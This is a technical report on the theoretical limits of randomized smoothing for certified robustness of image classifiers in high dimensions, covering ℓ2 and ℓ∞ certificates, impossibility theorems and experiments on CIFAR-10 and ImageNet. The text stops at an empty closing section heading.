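# Theoretical limits of randomized smoothing for certified robustness in high dimensions

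## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and where does dimension enter?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The margin of that vote gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the result. Without such protection, an attacker can usually make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly, using a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They tested many early defences only against the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Certified defences, such as randomized smoothing, come with a proof that covers every change up to a stated size.

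"Size" needs a definition. To a classifier, an image is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. In ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes, d is 150,528 at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. If δ is the list of changes an attacker makes, its ℓp norm is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p).

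When p = 2, the ℓp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker move one value across its whole range or a thousand values by about 8/255 each, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by 8/255 at once. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, call ℓ∞ the most standard setting for adversarial examples and say that budgets of 8 or 16 intensity steps out of 255 receive the most attention.

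### The guarantee for Gaussian noise

The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier is the original model, whose only job is to label noisy inputs. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under random noise. The noise comes from a smoothing distribution, usually a Gaussian that adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Let p1 be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label under this noise, and p2 the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change under any δ whose ℓ2 norm is below

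R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Here Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The certified radius R grows with the noise level and the margin of the vote. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of the same kind with smaller radii, one using differential privacy and the other using information theory.

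The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be a network of any size or design. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property of smoothing, meaning that the certificate depends only on the vote probabilities. In this report, a standard certificate is one that is computed only from p1 and p2 and is valid for every base classifier with those values.

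A certified label can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified. A classifier that gave every image the same label would certify every image but be useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

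### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The guarantee comes from the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of an input x and noisy copies of x + δ, which nearly coincide when δ is short compared with σ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres 0.1σ apart, this distance is about 0.04, so no label can gain or lose more than four percentage points of the vote, whatever the base classifier is.

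To find the exact radius, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst-case base classifier. With two labels, the region where the classifier gives the winning label must hold probability p1 under the cloud around x, and the worst such region holds as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, this region consists of the points with the lowest ratio of shifted density to original density, added until their total probability under the original cloud reaches p1. For two Gaussians with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Bending the boundary would replace points with a low ratio with points with a higher one, which would leave the winning label with more of the shifted cloud.

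This is also why the formula contains no d. Once the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise along δ matters, and that component is a one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ whether the image has three values or 150,528. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p1) away from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves the winning label with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ).

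By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius differently, by bounding how fast the vote can change. If a label has probability p, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ.

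R is the largest radius that can be certified from p1 and p2, because the base classifier could have a flat boundary. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote probabilities whose smoothed label changes under δ. The perturbations certified with Gaussian noise therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball. This limit is set by the worst base classifier, and a particular network's smoothed label may hold well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed label is the same at every input, but whose certified radius at one input can be made arbitrarily small.

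The probabilities must be calculated over all noisy copies, including any that the system discards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider systems that discard some copies, such as those on which the model is unsure. If a system discards 90% of copies and one label wins 90% of the rest, the reported probability is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy is kept and given that label is only 0.09. In one of their examples, the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19σ, although the label changes 0.1σ away.

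### What sampling adds

Nobody can compute p1 exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that label appears. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p1, using the Clopper–Pearson interval. They set p2 to one minus the bound, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹ of the bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence over the random draws.

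For most inputs, estimating the probability from samples reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks by less than 2%. The loss is larger when nearly all copies agree. Even if all n copies agree, the base classifier may still err on some very rare noise, so the best lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. This cap rises very slowly with n. A radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ needs about 24 million.

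Each copy requires another run of the network. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that tens of thousands of runs per input are still typical. Because extra runs take so much time, a much larger radius has to come from a larger σ in practice.

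### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Dimension enters when the attacker's budget uses a norm other than ℓ2. For p of 2 or more, the root mean square of the entries of δ is never larger than their p-th power mean:

‖δ‖₂ / d^(1/2) ≤ ‖δ‖p / d^(1/p), and so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖δ‖p.

Any change with ℓp norm below R / d^(1/2 − 1/p) therefore lies inside the certified ℓ2 ball. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) states the ℓp radius in this form. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the divisor is √d. The allowed ℓ∞ changes form a cube that must fit inside the ℓ2 ball, and in high dimensions the corners of a cube lie very far from its centre.

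With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16 for an image of any size. The ℓ∞ radius depends on the image's size.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ2 radius | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 5.35/255 | 0.76/255 |
| σ needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at the same p1 | 0.75 | 5.2 |

On ImageNet, the certificate does not cover changing every pixel by even one intensity step. With a unanimous vote, the ℓ∞ radius would still be at most about 1.25/255 at this noise level, because the number of samples caps it.

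With Gaussian noise and a standard certificate, a more careful proof cannot improve the ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. The certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so a cube with a slightly larger radius has corners outside it, and for each corner there is some base classifier whose smoothed label changes there. For the corner where every pixel value rises by ε, that base classifier compares the total brightness of the image with a threshold. The attack raises the total by dε, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because the errors in individual pixels partly cancel. The shift measured against the noise is therefore ε√d/σ, which grows with the size of the image even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

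The conversion is still useful when d and the budget are small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius, at least 3.9 percentage points more than the best earlier ℓ∞ defence.

### The price of more noise

For a fixed p1, R is proportional to σ, but raising σ also lowers p1 because the base classifier is less accurate on noisier images. Even at an ordinary setting of σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is near 1. A network trained only on clean photographs has had no training on such inputs, so practitioners either train the base classifier on noisy images or put a denoising model in front of it.

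Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with the second kind of system, in which a large diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans each copy before a classifier labels it. They obtained these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
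| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

Doubling the noise lowers accuracy by 18 points at radius zero, where the smoothed classifier only has to be right, but raises it in the last column. The σ = 0.5 entry in that column is zero because the number of samples caps the certified radius. With the 10,000 copies used in these tests, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only about 1.6. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius zero falls from 86.6% at σ = 0.25 to 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0.

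Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would need a σ of 5.2, which looks out of reach given these figures. It is more than five times the range from black to full brightness. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel, so a comparison at fixed σ is somewhat unfair to ImageNet. But this calculation covers only Gaussian noise, whose certified region is a ball, while an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can choose any perturbation within a cube. A different smoothing distribution might give a certified region that fits the cube better.

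There was reason to expect that some noise would work for ℓ∞, since other norms had suitable noise. Laplace noise certifies robustness to ℓ1 changes, where the sum of the absolute changes is limited, and a discrete kind of noise certifies robustness to ℓ0 changes, where the number of altered values is limited. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), many expected the success in ℓ2 to carry over to ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise would give similarly natural guarantees for general ℓp norms, but left the question open. The impossibility theorems of the year after their paper address whether any smoothing distribution can serve ℓ∞ as well as the Gaussian serves ℓ2, with a radius that does not shrink as d grows.

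## Can a better choice of noise certify a large ℓ∞ radius?

For standard certificates, a better choice of noise can increase the certified ℓ∞ radius by at most a constant factor. Several versions of this result, proved in 2020 and 2021, differ in the noise they cover and in what they assume. The simplest version starts from the attack that raises every pixel value by the same ε, which is also the attack that limits Gaussian noise.

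### Independent noise on each pixel

Kumar and colleagues consider noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. This class includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise applied independently to each pixel. Their worst-case base classifier depends only on the sum of the pixel values. It returns the winning label when the noise in the sum is below a threshold s₁, and the runner-up when that noise is above a threshold s₂. They choose the thresholds so that the two labels have probabilities p1 and p2.

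The proof then limits how far out the thresholds can be. Because the pixels are independent, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. Chebyshev's inequality bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, whatever its distribution. A symmetric quantity with standard deviation τ exceeds t with probability at most τ²/(2t²). The noise in the sum exceeds s₁ with probability 1 − p1, so s₁ is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p1)). In the same way, s₂ is at most σ√d/√(2p2). The attack raises the sum by dε, and the runner-up draws level when dε reaches the midpoint of s₁ and s₂. No standard certificate can therefore give an ℓ∞ radius above

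(σ / (2√2 · √d)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

For other norms with p above 2, d^(1/2 − 1/p) replaces √d. At p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the ℓ∞ bound is 7.07σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.33σ/√d. At equal σ, no noise in this class can certify a radius more than about three times the Gaussian one. For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5, the bound is 2.3/255.

Chebyshev's inequality allows for heavier tails than most noise has, so the bound is loose when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all of 100,000 copies agree, it permits 22 times the Gaussian radius. Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density at each pixel is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q). This family includes Laplace noise (q = 1) and Gaussian noise (q = 2). The bound is

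(2σ/√d) × (√ln(1/(1 − p1)) + √ln(1/p2)).

At p1 = 0.99 this bound is 3.7 times the Gaussian radius, slightly looser than the general bound, and it is tighter only above p1 ≈ 0.994. For the unanimous vote it is 3.3 times the Gaussian radius, and the ratio tends to 2√2, about 2.8, as p1 approaches 1.

Neither bound applies to noise with infinite variance, but the radius still shrinks with d for Cauchy noise, the standard example. Instead of adding pixel values, the base classifier can count the pixels whose noisy value is above their original value. If the noise has scale γ, raising every pixel by ε adds about dε/(πγ) to this count, whose standard deviation is only √d/2. At p1 = 0.99, the radius is therefore at most about 3.7γ/√d.

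### The shape of the noise

Uniform noise on each pixel certifies a much smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise, even though it fills a cube, the same shape as the set of perturbations available to an ℓ∞ attacker. Kumar and colleagues show that its radius is of order 1/d, compared with 1/√d for Gaussian noise. The radius is smaller because a diagonal shift moves the cube away from itself along every axis at once. Blum and colleagues calculate that a cube of half-width b, shifted by ε along each axis, shares a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of its volume with the original. At p1 = 0.99, the label can change once this fraction falls to 0.51, at ε ≈ 2.33σ/d. On ImageNet, that is 388 times smaller than the Gaussian radius at the same σ.

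Kumar and colleagues also give a bound of order 1/d for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball, but much of its decline with d comes from weaker noise. They hold the radius of the ball fixed, so the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel also shrinks as 1/d.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* works out which noise shape is best. Suppose the noise is uniform on some region. A small shift can reduce the winning label's probability by at most the fraction of the region that the shift leaves uncovered, so the best region of a given volume minimizes this fraction for the worst shift. The solution is a Wulff crystal, a shape known in physics for minimizing surface energy. More generally, noise whose density has level sets of this shape gives the largest radius for inputs with p1 just above one half.

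For an ℓ2 attacker the Wulff crystal is a ball, and for an ℓ1 attacker it is a cube. For an ℓ∞ attacker it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. In high dimensions it is a polytope that is very hard to sample from. Ball-shaped noise performs nearly as well, but cube-shaped noise does not, even though the ℓ∞ attacks form a cube.

How quickly a round distribution's density falls with distance from the centre matters little once d is large. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied this falloff in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*. For one of their two families of distributions, they derived an exact radius that converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d increases.

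*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives each pixel its own noise level σᵢ, and the certified ℓ2 radius then depends on the smallest σᵢ. The effect of the ℓ∞ attack that raises every pixel by ε depends on ε√(Σ 1/σᵢ²), which for a given total variance is smallest when all the σᵢ are equal. Uneven Gaussian noise can therefore enlarge the ℓ∞ radius only by raising p1, for example by adding less noise to the pixels on which the base classifier relies most.

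### Noise of any kind

Correlated noise is a more serious candidate. The brightness attack succeeds because independent errors cancel when the pixels are summed, but noise that adds the same random number to every pixel does not cancel. A modest offset of this kind would hide a uniform rise in brightness, though not an attack that raises half the pixels and lowers the other half.

Blum and colleagues extend this observation to a theorem about every noise distribution that is the same for all inputs. They require that, for every base classifier, no change of ℓp norm up to ε can alter the label when p1 − p2 exceeds δ. They first show that the noise must then be within total variation distance δ of any copy of it shifted by an allowed attack. If some event's probability were more than δ higher under the noise than under the shifted copy, a base classifier could choose labels at random, favouring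 one label when the event occurs. With suitable probabilities, that label would lead by more than δ at the original input but only tie at the shifted one, violating the requirement.

The second step shows that such noise must be widely spread. In one dimension, divide the line into intervals as long as the shift. The probabilities of any two intervals differ by at most δ, and intervals far from the centre have almost no probability, so no interval can hold more than δ. The noise must therefore occupy at least 1/δ intervals. In d dimensions, the proof applies this to attacks that raise or lower each pixel by ε. Each such attack has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. When d is a power of two, d of these patterns are mutually perpendicular, and for other values of d the proof uses at least d/2 patterns on a subset of the pixels. The noise must be wide along every one of them, and by Pythagoras the squared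 widths add up. If η is the noise vector, its mean squared length satisfies

E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) × (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ∞ this means an average variance per pixel of at least ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²). A defender cannot concentrate the required noise in a few unimportant pixels. Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest pixel, apply the bound to the rest, and repeat. They conclude that the variance of 99% of the pixels must grow as d^(1 − 2/p), which is proportional to d for ℓ∞.

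Gaussian noise with σ proportional to ε√d/δ meets the total variation condition, so the growth rate is exact, though the constant may not be. The table gives the σ needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| | p1 = 0.75, p2 = 0.25 (δ = 0.5) | p1 = 0.99, p2 = 0.01 (δ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ needed | 18 | 5.2 |
| Independent symmetric noise, minimum σ from Kumar and colleagues | 8.6 | 1.7 |
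| Any noise, minimum σ from Blum and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Practitioners already use σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, so the last row hardly restricts them at this image size. Part of the gap comes from the first step of the proof. Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 9 brings the total variation distance down to 0.5, but the label is safe only at σ ≈ 18. Most of the rest comes from the factor of 800, which Blum and colleagues did not try to improve. The theorem therefore leaves room for correlated noise to improve greatly on the Gaussian at real image sizes, although it rules out a better growth rate.

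Blum and colleagues also conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed. But their inequality only has to hold at one point in the tail, and a Gaussian whose σ grows as √d satisfies it.

### Noise that keeps images distinguishable

A lower bound on the noise does not show that the smoothed classifier fails, since a base classifier might still read very noisy images. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* makes this objection to Blum and colleagues, and calls their result indirect evidence. The paper replaces the size of the noise with a condition on what the noise destroys. Let q(x) be the distribution of noisy copies of the input x. The smoothing is "useful" if it meets two conditions:

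- **Robustness:** if x and y are less than ε apart, any set of images with probability at least 1/2 + s under q(x) has probability at least 1/2 under q(y).
- **Accuracy:** if x and y are at least 1 apart, there is some set of images whose probabilities under q(x) and q(y) differ by at least a.

The set of images stands for the region where a base classifier assigns one label. The accuracy condition requires only that some base classifier could tell the two inputs apart after smoothing, but for ℓ∞ it applies even to images that differ at a single pixel.

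Both conditions bound the total variation distance between noise distributions. Robustness implies that inputs within ε of each other have distributions at most 2s apart, and accuracy implies that inputs at distance 1 or more have distributions at least a apart. Smoothing therefore maps images, with distances in the ℓ∞ norm, to probability distributions, with distances in total variation. This map is an embedding, and its distortion is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches distances. A large certified radius would require an embedding with low distortion.

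No such embedding exists, which follows from a property of norms called cotype. A norm has cotype 2 with constant C if, for any vectors added with random signs, the average length of the sum is at least 1/C times the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. For ℓ2 and total variation distance, C does not depend on the dimension. For ℓ∞, C is at least √d, as we can see from d vectors that each change a different pixel by 1. Whatever the signs, every entry of their sum is 1 or −1, so the sum has length 1, while the square root of the sum of squared lengths is √d. For ℓp with p above 2, the same sum has length d^(1/p), so C is at least d^(1/2 − 1/p).

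A linear map between spaces whose constants differ this much must have a distortion of order √d. Smoothing is not a linear map, so the proof borrows results that Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn published in 2018. They turn any map with the two threshold properties into a linear embedding with distortion of order (s/a)^(1/4)/ε. This distortion must be at least of order √d, so for some constant K,

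ε ≤ K (s/a)^(1/4) / √d.

This argument works even if q(x) is not the same noise recentred at each input, so the theorem also covers noise that varies arbitrarily with the input, as well as correlated and heavy-tailed noise.

The published proof does not directly cover confident votes. It needs s/a to be at most 1/162, and a cannot exceed 1, so it directly covers only votes with p1 up to about 0.506. A vote of 0.99 has s = 0.49, far outside that range. The paper's summary is broader and rules out any nontrivial certified accuracy at larger radii. The paper gives no value for K, so the theorem yields no numerical ceiling for ImageNet. At high confidence, the tighter numerical limits cover only narrower classes of noise, such as the independent noise that Kumar and colleagues consider.

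### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink as well?

Gaussian noise certifies the same ℓ2 radius in every dimension if σ and p1 are fixed. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, nevertheless report a curse of dimensionality for ℓ2. Their theorem covers any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the bound as

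r < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p1 / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹ of a probability is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains that share of the noise.

The factor 5/√d comes from the geometry of high dimensions. A vector of length R that points in a random direction has less than a one in three million chance of reaching further than 5R/√d along a given axis. So for any noise distribution, there is some axis along which nearly all the noise inside a ball of radius R stays below 5R/√d. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at that distance, with R large enough for the winning label to have probability p1. If the input moves 5R/√d towards the boundary, the boundary passes through the centre of the noise, and by symmetry the label's probability falls to at most one half.

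But R also depends on the dimension. A Gaussian noise vector has a length close to σ√d, which cancels the bound's 1/√d factor. On ImageNet at p1 = 0.99, the bound is 5.02σ, while the true radius is 2.33σ and even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can certify only 3.8σ. The bound stays near 5σ as d grows, so the theorem does not imply that the ℓ2 radius shrinks for Gaussian noise at a fixed σ.

Smoothing's ℓ2 radius does shrink as the image grows if the total length of the noise is fixed, because each pixel then receives less noise. Xia and colleagues set σ = 1/√d in the graph that illustrates the decline, and so do Wu and colleagues on the poster for their paper. The claim that the radius falls as 1/√d is correct only under that convention. Experimenters don't follow it, and use at least as much noise per pixel on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

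Wu and colleagues give a tighter ℓ∞ limit for spherically symmetric noise than the one known for independent noise. With spherical symmetry, an attack works equally well in every direction, including the diagonal along which all pixels change equally. The ℓ∞ radius is then below 5R/d, or about 5σ/√d for noise with the same typical length as Gaussian noise. At p1 = 0.99 this limit is 2.2 times the radius that Gaussian noise achieves, compared with three times for independent noise. It also applies to spherically symmetric noise in which the pixels depend on one another, which Kumar and colleagues do not cover.

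### The shared premise

The theorems differ in the noise they allow and in what they hold fixed.

| | Noise covered | Held fixed | Result for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identical and symmetric at each pixel | σ, p1 and p2 | Radius at most of order σ/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any, but the same for every input | Radius and vote gap | σ must grow as √d at most pixels |
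| *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* | Any, and may vary with the input | Ability to distinguish inputs at distance 1 | Radius at most of order 1/√d, for p1 near one half |
| Wu and colleagues | Spherically symmetric | p1 and the length of the noise | Radius at most of order σ/√d for noise of Gaussian length |

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) groups these results as an "intrinsic barrier" of randomized smoothing, but they cover only standard certificates, which use nothing except the probabilities of the labels under the noise.

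The choice of base classifier in each proof relies on this premise. Kumar and colleagues use one that sums the pixels, Blum and colleagues one that tosses biased coins, and Wu and colleagues one with a flat boundary along an unfavourable axis. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* allows a label's region to be any set. A trained network may behave nothing like these classifiers, but a certificate based only on p1 and p2 cannot exclude them. If a certificate also used another measured property of the network that ruled these classifiers out, the theorems would not limit its radius.

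## Do the limits bind on real images?

To keep an ℓ∞ radius fixed as images grow, σ must grow in proportion to √d. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image and make the smoothed classifier trivial. But larger images also tolerate more noise, so the outcome depends on whether this tolerance grows as fast as √d.

### Averaging away the noise

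Cohen and colleagues show that the certified ℓ2 radius can grow with image resolution. Their construction starts with a smoothed classifier for images k pixels wide, with noise level σ. To label an image 2k pixels wide, it adds noise with standard deviation 2σ, replaces every 2 × 2 square of pixels with its average, and gives the result to the old base classifier. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation σ, so the base classifier receives the same kind of noisy image as before. The vote probabilities stay the same, and the certified radius doubles because the noise level has doubled.

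Doubling the width also doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius R/√d does not change. With this construction, the noise can grow as much as the theorems require without lowering p1, provided the smaller image is enough to identify the class, but the ℓ∞ radius never exceeds that of the smaller image.

An ImageNet image is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so averaging squares of 7 × 7 pixels reduces the σ of 5.2 that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires on ImageNet to 0.75 on a 32 × 32 thumbnail. The noise is therefore less extreme than it first appears, but still demanding. Even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, accuracy at σ = 0.75 would probably lie between the 73.5% and 48.0% that Sun and colleagues measured at σ = 0.5 and 1.0. Certifying a radius of 8/255 at that noise level is harder than labelling the image correctly, because the right class must win 99% of the vote rather than just more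 votes than any other class.

### Which differences survive the noise

The theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* covers noise of any kind, so it seems to rule out this way around the limits. But it relies on an accuracy condition that applies even to images that differ at a single pixel. The following calculation, which does not come from the papers, tests that condition.

For Gaussian noise, the total variation distance between noisy copies of two images x and y is

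2Φ(‖x − y‖₂ / (2σ)) − 1.

Let σ = c√d, which keeps the ℓ∞ radius constant. If images x and y differ by 1 in one pixel value, ‖x − y‖₂ is 1 and the total variation distance is 2Φ(1/(2c√d)) − 1, which falls towards zero as 1/√d. If they differ by h in every pixel value, ‖x − y‖₂ is h√d, so the √d cancels and the total variation distance is 2Φ(h/(2c)) − 1 for images of any size.

The table gives total variation distances for c = 0.0135, the value that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at p1 = 0.99.

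| | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 2,240 × 2,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.75 | 5.2 | 52 |
| One pixel value differs by 1 | 0.50 | 0.076 | 0.0076 |
| 1% of pixel values differ by 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Every pixel value differs by 16/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

As resolution increases, a difference that covers a fixed share of the image stays equally visible through the noise, while one that covers a fixed number of pixels disappears. Large images with this much noise therefore violate the accuracy condition. Because a tends to zero while s stays fixed, s/a eventually exceeds the 1/162 that the proof allows, and the theorem sets no limit. The class of a photograph rarely depends on one pixel value, so losing such small differences does little harm. The theorem does not by itself rule out useful classification of large images.

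The calculation does not show that a trained network would succeed. Total variation distance measures how well the best possible test can distinguish two images known in advance. A network has to recognise a class wherever the object appears and however bright it is, and many ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, differ mainly in fine detail.

Some differences are also too faint to certify with high confidence at any resolution. For two images to receive different labels, each with 99% of the vote, the total variation distance between the distributions of their noisy copies must be at least 0.98. Adding an object that covers 1% of the image and differs from its background by 0.2 produces a distance of only 0.54. At this noise level, therefore, no base classifier can give 99% of the vote to the correct label both when the object is present and when it is absent.

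### Experiments at different resolutions

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 images at their original size of 32 × 32 pixels and on copies reduced to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. They trained a separate ResNet-110 for each resolution, noise distribution and σ. After adding noise to the reduced images, they enlarged them to 32 × 32 by repeating pixels, so that every network had the same number of parameters. They certified 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

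Their results on rescaled images agree with the averaging argument. The highest noise level at which they could certify the median test image was 0.12 for images 8 pixels wide, 0.25 for 16 and 0.5 for 32. The tolerable noise therefore doubled with the width, though the measurement is coarse because they tried only four levels, each about double the last. With σ fixed at 0.12, the certified radius of the median image rose with resolution even for norms with p above 2, because the network's gain in accuracy on larger images outweighed the larger divisor d^(1/2 − 1/p).

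Kumar and colleagues compared several generalized Gaussian distributions with the same σ, and the median image's p1 was almost the same for all of them. This matters because their theorems limit the radius at a given p1, but don't rule out that some kinds of noise give a higher p1. The result covers only independent noise on one dataset.

Blum and colleagues instead enlarged CIFAR-10 images to widths of 48 and 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy curves were similar at all three sizes. They present this as support for their theorem, since the ℓ∞ radius depends on σ/√d as predicted. The result also shows that the extra noise need not reduce accuracy. However, the extra pixels in an enlarged image are redundant because they add no new detail.

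Results on ImageNet are less favourable. Kumar and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.25, the median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For larger p, the radius fell almost as fast as the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) predicts. They explain that people generally use high-resolution datasets for tasks that low-resolution images cannot support, so the extra pixels are not redundant.

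This comparison is harsher than it looks because it holds σ fixed. For the ℓ∞ radius to stay the same, the ℓ2 radius would have had to rise sevenfold. Cohen and colleagues, whose ImageNet data Kumar and colleagues used, certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, so a sevenfold rise would have taken the median above 1.75. With 100,000 samples, no ℓ2 radius at this σ can exceed about 0.95, so the test could not have produced a constant ℓ∞ radius however well the network classified noisy images.

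A fairer measure is how fast accuracy falls as σ rises. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers at radius zero.

| σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 67 | 57 | 44 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points on ImageNet, not much less than the 30 points on CIFAR-10. If ImageNet classes were recognisable from thumbnails, σ = 1.0 on ImageNet would do no more damage than σ = 0.14 on a 32 × 32 image, a sevenfold increase in noise tolerance. The actual increase seems far smaller, but ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

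At small radii, Gaussian smoothing can still be competitive for ℓ∞. Blum and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12 and TRADES, a method that penalises a network when an attack changes its output. They certified 62.6% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unaltered images. In their comparison, which excludes models that used extra data or pretraining, a smoothed model from Salman and colleagues came second with 60.8%, and the best method without smoothing certified about 54%. Blum and colleagues still consider 62.6% too low for security-critical uses, for which they suggest at least 70%.

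### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

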